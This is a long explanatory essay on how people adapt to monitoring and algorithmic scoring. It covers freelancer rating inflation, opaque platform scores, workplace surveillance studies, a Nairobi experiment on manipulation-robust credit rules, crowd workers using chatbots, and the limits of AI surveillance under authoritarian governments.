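For a time, the platform privately asked clients whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show the answer to freelancers or other clients. About 15 per cent answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4 per cent gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28 per cent gave at least four stars. Over the nine months that Filippas and colleagues compare, the private scores fell while the public ones rose slightly. Both measures covered the same clients and contracts, so a change in the mix of jobs cannot explain the difference.

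The other measure was what clients wrote. Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the words, then applied it to later ones. Clients in 2015 gave more stars than the model predicted, a sign that their standards were lower than those of the early clients. Clients who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. By this method, more than half of the increase over six years came from lower standards. An earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put the share at 35 to 45 per cent or more, so the figure depends on the method. Both estimates are too low if clients' language also became kinder.

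Filippas and colleagues attribute the rise in ratings to the harm a bad one does. Clients know that a freelancer gets less work after a low score, and many would rather not cause that or deal with the complaint, so they round up. As more freelancers have perfect scores, four stars looks worse and does more damage, which makes the next client reluctant to give it. Uber drivers encouraged the same process with signs in their cars telling passengers that four stars was a failing grade.

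After ten months of asking clients to score freelancers privately, the platform began to publish each freelancer's average. It combined the scores in batches, so freelancers could rarely tell which client had given which score. The private scores began to rise at once, while the tone of the written reviews hardly changed. Clients were nearly anonymous and had little to fear from angry freelancers, so they most likely gave higher scores to avoid hurting freelancers' prospects.

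The inflated ratings still contained some information. Based on figures from Filippas and colleagues for the period of the private question, about 5 per cent of public ratings above 4.75 came from clients who would probably or definitely not hire the freelancer again, compared with about 57 per cent of lower ratings. A client could therefore treat any rating that wasn't nearly perfect as a warning. But the ratings had largely stopped distinguishing good freelancers from excellent ones, which is the distinction that matters most to a client choosing from a page of perfect scores.

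The problem extends beyond one company. The 2022 version of the paper reports that average ratings rose substantially in five online marketplaces. For the four outside the main study, it does not separate rating inflation from better service.

### Working for a hidden score

In *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Rahman studied a freelancing platform where nearly everyone had close to five stars. Because ratings no longer distinguished workers, the platform introduced a new score and did not disclose how it worked. *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), Rahman's summary for the Marxist Sociology Blog, describes freelancers whose scores fell at the end of a project on which nothing seemed to have gone wrong, while others' scores rose or stayed the same. Freelancers could not appeal. One highly rated worker compared the score to a grade based on unknown criteria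 and asked, "how are you supposed to improve?"

Freelancers who thought they had worked out the scoring formula could not confirm it, because the algorithm changed or other people had a different experience. In his doctoral dissertation, *Invisible cages* (2019), Rahman called the result "superstitious reactivity". A freelancer who replies to messages within the hour and then sees her score rise may keep replying that quickly for years, whether or not speed affects the score.

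Freelancers' reactions depended on whether their score had dropped and how much they needed the platform. Some experimented with ways to raise their score, while others did less on the platform to avoid damaging it. Those who relied on the platform and whose score had fallen tried to persuade clients to hire them privately, even though the platform could suspend them for it. Those who did not rely on the platform looked for work elsewhere. Both responses cost the platform revenue and took work out of its records. A freelancer who has moved her best clients off the platform looks less active in those records, and perhaps less successful, even if she has more work than before.

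The platform had a reason to keep its scoring rule secret. In the model of strategic classification, people can adapt only to a rule they know, so hiding the rule makes it harder to game. It also makes improvement harder, because a freelancer who doesn't know whether the score rewards punctuality, repeat clients or low prices cannot choose which to work on.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires platforms to tell workers what their automated systems monitor, which main factors go into automated decisions and how much weight each has. Platforms must also give reasons for suspending or closing an account. Workers will have less need to guess how the systems work, but they will also learn which measures are worth inflating. A platform that discloses a weight on active hours, for instance, can expect more drivers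 to log hours in places with little demand.

### What monitoring does to employees on average

Employees usually have a contract and a manager, and software also monitors many of them by counting calls, logging keystrokes or tracking vehicles. Employers use it because they pay for people's time but cannot see how they spend it, particularly when they work at home, and because someone who slacks leaves more work for colleagues. Monitoring can also detect theft, prevent accidents and settle disputes, sometimes in the employee's favour. In Cowboy State Daily's *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires* (2022), the store manager Johnathan Williams says the records can prove that somebody was at work when the time clock failed to register it.

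In 2025 the OECD published a survey of more than 6,000 managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Many thought that algorithmic management improved their decisions, but they also worried about unclear accountability, tools whose logic was hard to follow and employees' health. The survey cannot establish whether the decisions were in fact better, and it did not include the workers most affected.

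Two papers pool studies that compare monitored with unmonitored people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covers 73 samples with 17,512 people, though some of those samples compare only different kinds of monitoring. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covers 70 samples. Both report their results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

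| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing | Not in the main results | 0.09 |

The effects of monitoring on stress are small. If half the employees are monitored and stress follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen monitored employee is more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56 per cent of the time, and 0.19 means about 61 per cent. But Ravid and colleagues found more stress regardless of what the monitoring was for or what it recorded, although no study of monitoring used purely for training had measured stress.

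The results for performance may disappoint employers. Ravid and colleagues found a small gain (0.11) when they looked only at how well people did their main tasks. In a later, expanded analysis, they found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. The two teams drew on much of the same literature, so their agreement on this point is not independent confirmation.

Monitoring may improve performance in some workplaces and harm it in others, even though the average effect is near zero. Ravid and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between monitoring and performance lies between −0.18 and 0.28 in 80 per cent of settings. The stated purpose may explain part of this variation. Task performance was higher under monitoring for safety or administration (0.20), while monitoring with no stated purpose had no detectable effect (−0.05). However, the ranges of uncertainty overlap, and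 each figure comes from ten samples or fewer. Melissa Wheeler of RMIT University, who examined a review of 57 studies, also found results in both directions. She told HRD in *Is employee monitoring effective?* that there is no consensus in the literature that digital surveillance raises performance.

Employers can also learn little from many of the studies about the effects of being monitored by software for years. Siegel and colleagues cite an experiment in which undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. They found that laboratory studies probably understate the relationships found in real workplaces, but most workplace research comes from call centres, where the work is unusually easy to count. Performance targets and feedback may add to monitored workers' dissatisfaction and stress, which fits Schlund and Zitek's finding that people object more to software when it evaluates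 them.

### Monitoring and rule-breaking

Monitoring is positively correlated with the counterproductive behaviour that some employers install it to prevent. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of more than 100 American employees. Monitored employees were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. The survey alone does little to show that monitoring causes this behaviour, because an employer with a theft problem has more reason to buy cameras.

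Thiel and colleagues ran an experiment with 200 employees. They told half of them they would be monitored electronically, then gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. Monitored participants were more likely to cheat and more likely to think that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. The researchers believe this shift in responsibility is why more of them cheated. Treating participants respectfully and paying the promised reward reduced the effect.

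This appears to contradict the evidence from the fundraising company, where callers cheated more when audits became rarer, but those audits could expose individual false pledges. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring deters misconduct when detection has an immediate consequence, such as when a shop worker will be dismissed if a camera records a theft. General surveillance may offend people without making any particular act of misconduct much riskier. The same would follow from Frey's argument about distrust and from Williams's experience that heavy-handed managers provoke passive-aggressive behaviour that is hard to catch.

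How employees respond to monitoring also depends on what the software measures. Keystrokes and mouse movements are easy to record but have little to do with the value of most office work. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees after investigating claims that they had simulated keyboard activity. If the bank had judged them by the applications they processed, they would have had no reason to fake it.

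Warehouse scanners are tied more closely to the job. In a decision published in January 2024, the French data protection authority described how Amazon's scanners flagged workers who had scanned nothing for ten minutes, and any item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, because rushing could cause mistakes. Under the multitask model, an employer who rewards speed and worries about accuracy should add a check like the second one. That check also leaves workers very little choice about how to do the job.

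Vice reported in 2021 that AI cameras in Amazon delivery vans recorded an unsafe following distance when another car cut in front. A low score may therefore reflect the traffic on a route more than the driving. Drivers on busy roads cannot prevent these errors by driving better, so they have more reason than others to obstruct the camera or look for an easier route.

### Where monitoring helps

Some of the best results come from settings where the employer records something close to what it wants. Siegel and colleagues cite a study in which airline captains reduced their fuel use, especially when they had a target to meet. Fuel is a direct cost to the airline, although the airline would still have to check that captains had not saved it by sacrificing punctuality or safety. In *The Invisible Eye*, a study of call centres, employees handled calls better when electronic assessments were more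 frequent. The assessments scored the quality of calls, so employees could not do well merely by answering more of them. The study did not assign the frequency at random, so better-run teams may simply have held more assessments.

In *Cleaning House* (2015), Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants whose owners installed software that detects theft by staff. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because existing staff changed their behaviour rather than because they were replaced. The fall in theft is less certain, since staff might have found methods that the software missed. Higher sales are harder to fake, and they brought waiters more in legitimate tips. If the multitask model applies, waiters who could no longer profit from stealing put that effort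 into selling.

The hospital sensors described earlier measured the effect of a visiting observer. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai, Hofmann and Milkman, 2017), the sensors themselves did the monitoring. Staff in 71 hospital units wore badges that let the system record whether each of them cleaned their hands when they should. Compliance rose substantially, then gradually declined over the three and a half years of the study. Several units stopped monitoring individuals, and compliance there fell below its level before the monitoring began. Frey's theory predicts this if staff had come to think of hand cleaning as something they did for the system. They may also have lost the habit of remembering without it. A hospital that measured only the first months would have recorded the initial improvement but not the drop after monitoring stopped.

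## How adaptation damages the data AI systems learn from

A model trained only on the first months of a hospital's hand-hygiene monitoring would predict high compliance even in units that had since stopped monitoring.

A developer usually needs many past cases to train a model that makes predictions about people. Each case consists of features, the facts the system can observe, and a label, the outcome it should predict. For a lender, the features might be an applicant's phone records, and the label might be whether she repaid her loan. People who adapt to monitoring can damage these data in four ways.

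| Damage | How it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing records | People fall silent or leave | Unhappy employees stop complaining in the company chat, so a model that estimates morale learns mostly from contented messages |
| Altered features | People change what the system observes in order to get a better result | Loan applicants make extra phone calls because a lender's app rewards them |
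| Wrong labels | People game the outcome that the model is meant to predict | Fundraisers record false pledges, and their company uses the pledges to train a model that predicts who will donate |
| Drift | Each model changes people's behaviour, and so the data for the next model | Drivers rush to an area where an app predicts high fares, and the high fares disappear |

The same behaviour can damage data in more than one way. Inflated ratings on a freelancing platform are wrong labels if the platform trains a model to predict which freelancers will satisfy clients. They are altered features if the platform uses past ratings to predict who will finish a job on time.

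### Why more of the same data does not help

Developers often respond to a poor model by collecting more data. This works when the errors in the data are random, because they tend to cancel out in a large sample. Errors caused by adaptation mostly point in one direction, so a larger sample tends not to remove them.

Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 employees are unhappy but only 100 of them say so in the company chat, while all 600 contented employees say they are content. A model based on the chat will estimate that 100 out of 700, or 14 per cent, are unhappy, when the true figure is 40 per cent. If the company were a hundred times as large and people behaved the same way, the estimate would still be 14 per cent. The margin of error would shrink from about 2.6 percentage points to 0.26, so the company would be more confident in the same wrong estimate.

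When people alter their features, the data lose information. In the earlier example of a lender with a cutoff of 60, ten unreliable applicants raised their scores to match those of fifty reliable ones. With more applicants, the lender could establish very precisely that one in six people with a score of 60 is unreliable, but it still couldn't tell which people those are. To tell them apart, it needs a feature that the unreliable applicants have not changed.

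Wrong labels are harder to notice because developers normally test a model on data from the same source as the training data. A fundraising company that trained its model on false pledges would also test it on false pledges. The model could pass the test by predicting which calls end in a recorded pledge, and the company would discover the problem only when the donations didn't arrive.

Drift is different because data collected under a new rule contain some information about how people respond to rules. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulated a decision-maker who pays people according to three behaviours. The most informative behaviour was also the easiest to change. An ordinary regression relied on it almost entirely, so when people changed it, the average squared error rose from 0.25 to about 4,200. Retraining on the new data moved the weight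 to the other two behaviours and cut the error to about 1,500. But people then had no reason to manipulate the first behaviour, so it looked informative again and the next retraining returned to it. After a thousand rounds, the rule was still swinging back and forth. A rule that accounted for people's responses from the start had an error of 6.9.

The decision-maker in that simulation retrained only on data from the latest round. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports a slightly different simulation in which the decision-maker retrained on data from all previous rounds. The error fell from almost 4,000 to about 8 after two retrainings, and after a thousand it was within about 1 per cent of the error of the rule that allowed for people's responses. A developer who faces drift should therefore keep the old data and record which model was in use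 when people produced them.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and his co-authors also tested the idea on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They modelled the experiment on digital credit, in which an app collects data on how people use their phones and turns it into a credit score. At the time, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. Borrowers were already gaming the scores. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's approval rule, took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

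Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people for being classified in a certain way. Their app, Smart Sensing, ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 features, including when people called and texted, which apps they used and how they charged their phones. Every Wednesday the app offered each participant a challenge for the week. Participants had to accept before they saw the details, so that nobody could drop out over a challenge they disliked.

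In control weeks, participants received a flat payment whatever they did, so the researchers could see how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid them for one behaviour, or sometimes charged them for it. For example, it might offer 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for every text sent in the evening, up to a limit. The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random.

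These random prices allowed them to estimate how hard each behaviour is to change. In their model, a person who normally does something x₀ times a week and changes this to x bears a cost of c(x − x₀)²/2, in effort or inconvenience. If each extra action earns β, she gains most by choosing

x = x₀ + β/c

so a behaviour that responds strongly to a small payment must have a low c. The estimate was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, measured in cents. A reward of one cent would therefore lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week, or to make only two more calls. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, since they depend on other people. The average length of a call had a c of more than three million, which probably just means that payments had no clear effect on it.

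Manipulation harms a rule of this kind mainly because some people respond more than others. If every applicant sent 29 extra texts, a lender who knew this could subtract 29. When the number varies, the lender can't tell a frequent texter from somebody who is good at gaming the rule. In Nairobi, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th.

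In the last phase, the app offered some participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if their phone use led it to classify them as having a high income. Other challenges rewarded them for being classified as intelligent or skilled with technology. The researchers compared a standard rule, fitted to the control weeks with LASSO, a common method, with a robust rule that took the estimated costs into account. They limited both rules to three features so that participants could understand them. The table shows how much each rule paid, in cents, for behaviour that suggested a high income.

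| Weekly behaviour | Estimated c | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each text sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | 0.037 | +0.065 | Not used |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | Not used | −0.121 |
| Each call made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, which are fairly hard to change, and cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to see either the offer alone or the offer with the exact formula and a calculator for working out their earnings. They measured the typical gap between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics.

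| Typical payment error, all targets | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with no reward for changing | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rewards, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rewards, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Once participants knew the formula, the robust rule's error was 11 per cent lower than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). Disclosure increased the standard rule's error by 23 per cent. Björkegren and his co-authors put the increase at only 9.3 per cent for a decision-maker who discloses the formula and switches to the robust rule at the same time. Part of that advantage comes from the switch, since disclosure increased the robust rule's own error by 11 per cent.

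The experiment is good evidence that anticipating manipulation helps, but weaker evidence of how much. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495). The overall result combines income with several other targets, some of which are themselves records of phone use, such as the number of texts a person had sent in an early week. Phone data explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income even when nobody had a reason to manipulate them, so neither rule could identify high earners well. The researchers' model had also predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard rule after disclosure, but the actual error was $4.64. People gamed the rule less effectively than predicted, perhaps because each challenge lasted only a week.

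### Annotators who use chatbots

The Nairobi researchers had reliable labels because participants had described their income and skills in a survey when they enrolled, before any reward depended on the answers. Many AI developers instead buy labels from people paid by the task on platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These workers categorise images, write answers and rate chatbot output. The client wants a person's judgement but receives text or a ticked box. A worker can produce the text faster by pasting the task into a chatbot, without exercising any judgement.

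Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to summarise a text. Later that year, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* put the figure at around 30 per cent for a similar task on Prolific. Asking people not to use a language model, and disabling copy and paste to make it harder, cut use by about half. But chatbots are especially good at summarising, so these figures may not apply to other work.

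Xu and Malkin (2026) give a more recent estimate in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. In July and August 2025, they collected 250 responses to an ordinary five-minute survey about drones and privacy and looked for signs of chatbot use, mainly pasted text. They flagged under 10 per cent of participants on Prolific and over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval ratings above 98 per cent, so a high rating did not rule out likely chatbot use.

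These percentages are uncertain, because each comes from about 50 people and nobody knows for sure who used a chatbot. The researchers could easily miss someone who retyped a chatbot's answer, and might wrongly suspect someone who pasted in her own notes. They also told participants in the consent form that they would record what participants typed, which may have discouraged some from using a chatbot. Even so, the difference between the platforms is too large to be due to chance. Developers who want to know how much of their data is contaminated should measure it on their own platform and task rather than rely on someone else's figure.

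The 2023 study on prevention found that chatbot answers were high in quality but similar to one another, which is a problem when the data is meant to show how people differ. If a thousand workers pass on a chatbot's opinion, the client pays a thousand times for the same opinion. A new model trained on such answers learns to imitate an older model, and repeated rounds of this can steadily reduce the variety in what models produce, which is known as model collapse.

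Some text written by language models enters research without readers being told. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed text from language models. More than half of those 44 excluded it, but six kept at least some of it with no special treatment. Others among the 100 probably received such text without noticing, since researchers with more experience of crowdsourcing were more likely to have noticed it. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to answer parts of the survey itself.

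Commercial developers have the same problem. Futurism describes internal documents, obtained by the magazine Inc., about a programme in which Scale AI supplied training data to Google in 2023 and 2024. Supposedly expert contractors submitted "spam" that included gibberish and GPT-generated reasoning. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reports that several contractors who worked on improving OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do it. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors audit them for such shortcuts. The number of dismissals is a poor measure of how common the practice is, because it depends on how hard the agencies look.

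Using AI to check annotators' work may make the problem worse. In the captioning experiment described earlier, people pasted text about twice as often when they expected ChatGPT to grade them. A developer who uses AI checks to save money may therefore receive less human work.

Help from a language model can also improve labels if the developer controls when annotators see it. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled what sentences reveal about the people who said them. They saw a model's answers only after making their own judgement, so that those answers could not influence it. The labels they applied were usually right, but they missed many cases that the model caught, such as an Italian diner's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. An expert then settled the disagreements. The annotators' miss rate was often around half, but it was measured on sentences selected because of disagreement,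 so it overstates how much they missed in the whole collection.

### Recording emergency care

Recording medical care to collect training data may change the care itself. A growing number of hospitals film the resuscitation of children, partly to train models that document procedures and assess the team. De Masi and colleagues ask whether these models will learn from normal practice. They worry that clinicians who know they are being recorded will hide their emotions, avoid unconventional but appropriate decisions, and favour actions that are easy to document.

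Their evidence is indirect. They cite interviews and similar research on video review in paediatric trauma care, where recording affected decisions and limited how much emotion staff expressed. They also cite a study that counted 3.75 hand-hygiene events an hour when clinicians were observed and 1.48 when they were not. A model trained only on the observed hours would predict about two and a half times as much hand cleaning as usually takes place. But a meta-analysis they mention found that people reported changing their behaviour less often for cameras than for human observers. Studies with a human observer may therefore exaggerate the effect of AI recording.

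Whether a change in behaviour damages the data depends on where the hospital will use the model. If the hospital keeps recording every resuscitation, the recorded care is the care patients receive, and the model describes it correctly. The model will be wrong about wards without cameras, and it may become wrong about the recorded ones if staff gradually stop noticing the equipment. The change may also be for the better, since reviewing videos of newborn resuscitations improves care and makes staff follow guidelines more closely.

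Permanent recording doesn't solve the problem of what clinicians leave unsaid. Surveys that De Masi and colleagues cite found that about half of physicians oppose recording consultations because they fear lawsuits. Suppose a doctor used to voice her doubts about a diagnosis but now keeps quiet because a lawyer might hear them. The patient's condition is the same, but a model that predicts complications from what the team says no longer receives a useful warning. Her colleagues don't hear it either, which is a more immediate danger than a worse model.

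### Self-censored text in language models

Language models learn largely from published text, so they cannot learn directly from what people decided not to publish. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang (2024) argues that this matters most for languages whose speakers live mainly under one authoritarian government. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, where censors delete posts, paid commentators and bots repeat the official line, and citizens who fear punishment censor themselves. China also bans Wikipedia, and the government-backed alternative, Baidu Baike, has over 27 million entries, about twenty times as many as the Chinese Wikipedia. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) point out that data made uniform by censorship and propaganda can also affect AI that companies build in democracies.

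When Yang asked ChatGPT why Mao Zedong was a great leader, it praised him more in Chinese than in English. This was a single, leading question, and the result cannot separate self-censorship from other causes. Chinese text would be more favourable to Mao if criticism had been deleted, if people had been paid to praise him, if they had been afraid to criticise him, or if they sincerely admired him.

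Developers also influence a model's answers directly, for instance by training it to refuse certain subjects. In 2026 the political scientist Jennifer Pan and a co-author published a study in *PNAS Nexus* that reportedly found that developers' interventions matter more than training data. Researchers can try to separate the two influences by asking one model the same questions in several languages. If the answers differ, that suggests an effect of the training text. They can also ask several companies' models the same questions in one language, where differences suggest intervention. Neither comparison fully separates the two, because a company can treat languages differently and can choose its own training text. Yang's example and the reported finding are compatible, since text can influence a model's answers even where the developer influences them more.

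Self-censorship could also distort models in democracies. Americans in the experiments by Morales and Samahita expressed less conservative views when they knew their answers might be published. If people hold back in the same way on social media, a model trained on their posts will underestimate how common conservative views are, however many posts it learns from. Developers could estimate the gap by comparing the model's estimates of public opinion with the results of anonymous surveys or secret ballots. They should be cautious with online surveys, since language models may now write some of the answers.

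### When adaptation makes the data better

When an exam leads students to study, their marks rise because they know more. The 2020 version of the Kenyan paper uses this example to show that a decision-maker may want people to change the features it measures. The students have improved rather than gamed the exam, so a model trained on their new marks learns something true.

Digital credit may sometimes work this way. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people named getting a larger digital loan as one of their top five reasons for saving in mobile accounts. A customer who builds up savings to qualify is a better risk than before if she keeps them, but not if she borrowed the money from a cousin and returns it the next day. The lender can find out which is more common by comparing the repayment rates of customers who began saving after learning that savings count towards a loan and customers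 who had always saved. If the rates are the same, savings are still a good predictor of repayment.

Even gaming a system can add information when the people the system is looking for find gaming it easier than others do. Suppose a lender rewards applicants for keeping their phones charged. The reward doesn't make anyone more reliable, but if people who plan ahead respond to it and others forget, a full battery becomes a better sign of planning. The lender would need repayment records to know this had happened, because the same rise in battery levels could come from applicants who leave a spare phone on a charger.

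### Remedies and their costs

A developer can rely on features that are hard to fake, as the robust rule did in Nairobi. This makes predictions somewhat less accurate when people are not gaming the system. In the control weeks, the robust rule's error was about 2 per cent higher than the standard rule's. Guessing which features are hard to fake is also difficult. Average battery level was among the best predictors in the Kenyan data but also among the easier ones to manipulate.

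Measuring how hard behaviours are to change through months of weekly payments is expensive, so Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also tried asking people hypothetical questions. They compare the two methods in their online appendix. The survey suggested that making calls was only about 1.4 times as hard to change as sending texts, while the experiment suggested it was about 14 times as hard. According to the researchers' model, a rule based on the survey would still achieve about four fifths of the robust rule's improvement when predicting income, but none of it when predicting intelligence.

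Keeping the score secret is cheaper, and it worked fairly well in the short run. When participants did not know the formula, 61 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against the direction it rewarded, and the standard rule's error was only 3 per cent higher than in the control weeks. But participants had a week for each challenge and could gain at most about $10, while the fraudster with 30 SIM cards had months and could gain much more. The lender's losses also came all at once. Secrecy conflicts with European data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems, and it prevents people from improving in the ways a lender would like.

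Random audits can fix problems that more data of the same kind cannot, because they give the developer a small set of trustworthy labels. If an expert rechecks 200 labels chosen at random from 10,000 and finds 40 mistakes, the error rate is about 20 per cent, give or take 5.5 points. The selection has to be random because checking only suspicious work would miss the people who are best at hiding what they do. Audits may also deter cheating, as they did for many callers at the fundraising company.

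An auditor needs a way to establish the truth, but no reliable test can show that a short answer came from a chatbot, and no expert can correct an answer about somebody's own opinion. The 44 researchers who had noticed text from language models most often reported two signs, a style that resembled AI and unusually fast work. Seventeen rejected submissions, and the same number blocked workers. An honest worker who writes quickly and fluently could lose her pay on this evidence. Making cheating harder can also backfire. When Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, data quality fell.

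Comparison data from people who have no reason to adapt is often more informative. In Nairobi, the researchers typically set aside about a third of the participants each week as controls. The app still monitored them, so the comparison showed the effect of the rewards but not of the monitoring. A lender cannot copy this design with its own applicants, who all want a loan, but it could pay people who are not applying to share their phone data. Hospital rooms without cameras provide no footage to compare, so researchers would need another record from both kinds of room, such as infections or dispenser counts.

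The remaining option is to model the response, as the robust rule does. Its main advantage is that the decision-maker can publish the rule and lose less accuracy. But people may discover easier ways to change their behaviour than the ones they used during the experiment. The researchers prepared for this by holding focus groups to find the easiest tricks and discussing them with participants at the start. Their 2020 simulation suggests that even a rough estimate of how hard each behaviour is to change can be useful. When they doubled the estimates and ignored links between behaviours, the rule's error rose from 1.9 to 10.8, compared with almost 4,000 for an ordinary regression. However, the simulated people responded in the general way that the model assumed, and real people may not.

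Modelling how people respond also doesn't correct for missing people or wrong labels. The robust rule depended on the survey participants completed before they had any reason to lie. Lenders usually use repayment as the label, which is harder to fake than stated income but exists only for applicants who received a loan.

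## What adaptation means for AI surveillance of populations

A government that watches its population may welcome adaptation, because it often wants people to behave differently, whereas a lender loses money when applicants adapt to its score. Most such governments want to deter people from protesting, organising or breaking the law. They also want to learn what people think and plan, so that officials can settle a grievance or arrest an organiser before a crowd gathers.

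The aims conflict because frightened people hide what they think. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, points out that this explains some surprising habits of authoritarian governments, such as running opinion polls that only officials may read. This lets rulers learn what the public thinks without revealing it to the public. Similarly, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), China lets the internet keep supplying the central government with information while trying to prevent citizens from using it to free themselves from the state.

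### The arithmetic of hidden discontent

Write d for the share of people who are discontented and h for the share of those people who hide it. The discontent that a government can record is then

r = d(1 − h)

and the government observes only r. If 10 per cent of people are discontented and 80 per cent of them hide it, the record shows 2 per cent. It shows the same if 2 per cent are discontented and nobody hides it.

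| Discontented | Share of them who hide it | Discontent on record |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 2% |
| 10% | 80% | 2% |
| 20% | 90% | 2% |
| 40% | 95% | 2% |

Trends are no more reliable. Suppose 10 per cent of people are discontented but half of them hide it, so a government records 5 per cent. It then adds monitoring, and the recorded figure falls to 2 per cent. The officials who bought the system could report a success, even though discontent may be unchanged, with 80 per cent of discontented people now hiding it, or may have doubled, with 90 per cent hiding it.

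For a ruler who only wants quiet, however, 2 per cent is the right number, because it is the share of people who complain aloud. He makes a mistake if he takes it for the share who are unhappy. That mistake is dangerous because the share of unhappy people who hide their discontent (h) can change much faster than the share who are unhappy (d). If a small protest goes unpunished and h drops from 80 to 20 per cent, recorded discontent jumps from 2 to 8 per cent although nobody has changed their mind. Farrell cites East Germany's government in 1989 and Tunisia's before the Arab Spring as examples of governments that fell unexpectedly.

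### The case that AI strengthens control

The best-known argument that AI favours dictators comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. His *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates them in one place. In the twentieth century nobody could process so much information centrally, and Harari gives this as one reason the Soviet economy lagged behind the American one. He argues that machine learning removes this handicap and works better with more data. A government that puts everything about a billion people into one database should therefore end up with better algorithms than one that respects privacy and has partial information on a million.

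This argument is convincing for data that people cannot change, such as their DNA, which the government in Harari's example orders everyone to have sequenced. It is much less convincing for opinions, because a billion guarded posts give a very precise estimate of what people dare to write, which may differ from what they think.

AI surveillance may also help rulers in ways that do not depend on accurate data. The political scientist Steven Feldstein, in a paper that The Living Library summarises, argues that it costs less than traditional surveillance and reduces the problem of disloyal agents. A ruler who relies on thousands of informers and police officers has to worry that they will lie to him or refuse an order.

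The strongest evidence that surveillance AI suppresses protest comes from China. For *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected 9,267 news-based records of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. They matched the contracts with 7,837 firms that make facial recognition software to find out when the police and other security agencies in each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, had bought such software.

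Agencies bought more of it after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2. This makes it hard to tell whether the software works, because the police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as an outside trigger. From 18 weather variables, a statistical procedure picked the combinations, such as thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere in China, that best predicted local unrest. The researchers then asked whether the same weather led to less unrest where agencies already had more software. Without its control variables, their equation is

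unrest = β₁A + β₂W + β₃(A × W)

where A is the stock of software contracts up to the previous quarter and W is how favourable the weather is to unrest, both in standard deviations from the average. They estimated β₂ at 0.92 and β₃ at −0.23. In a prefecture with an average stock, an increase of one in W therefore raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock is one standard deviation larger, the increase is 0.69, about a quarter less. For a combined stock of software and high-resolution cameras, they report that the effect of the weather halves, and their coefficients imply a cut of about 60 per cent. Cameras without the software had no such effect.

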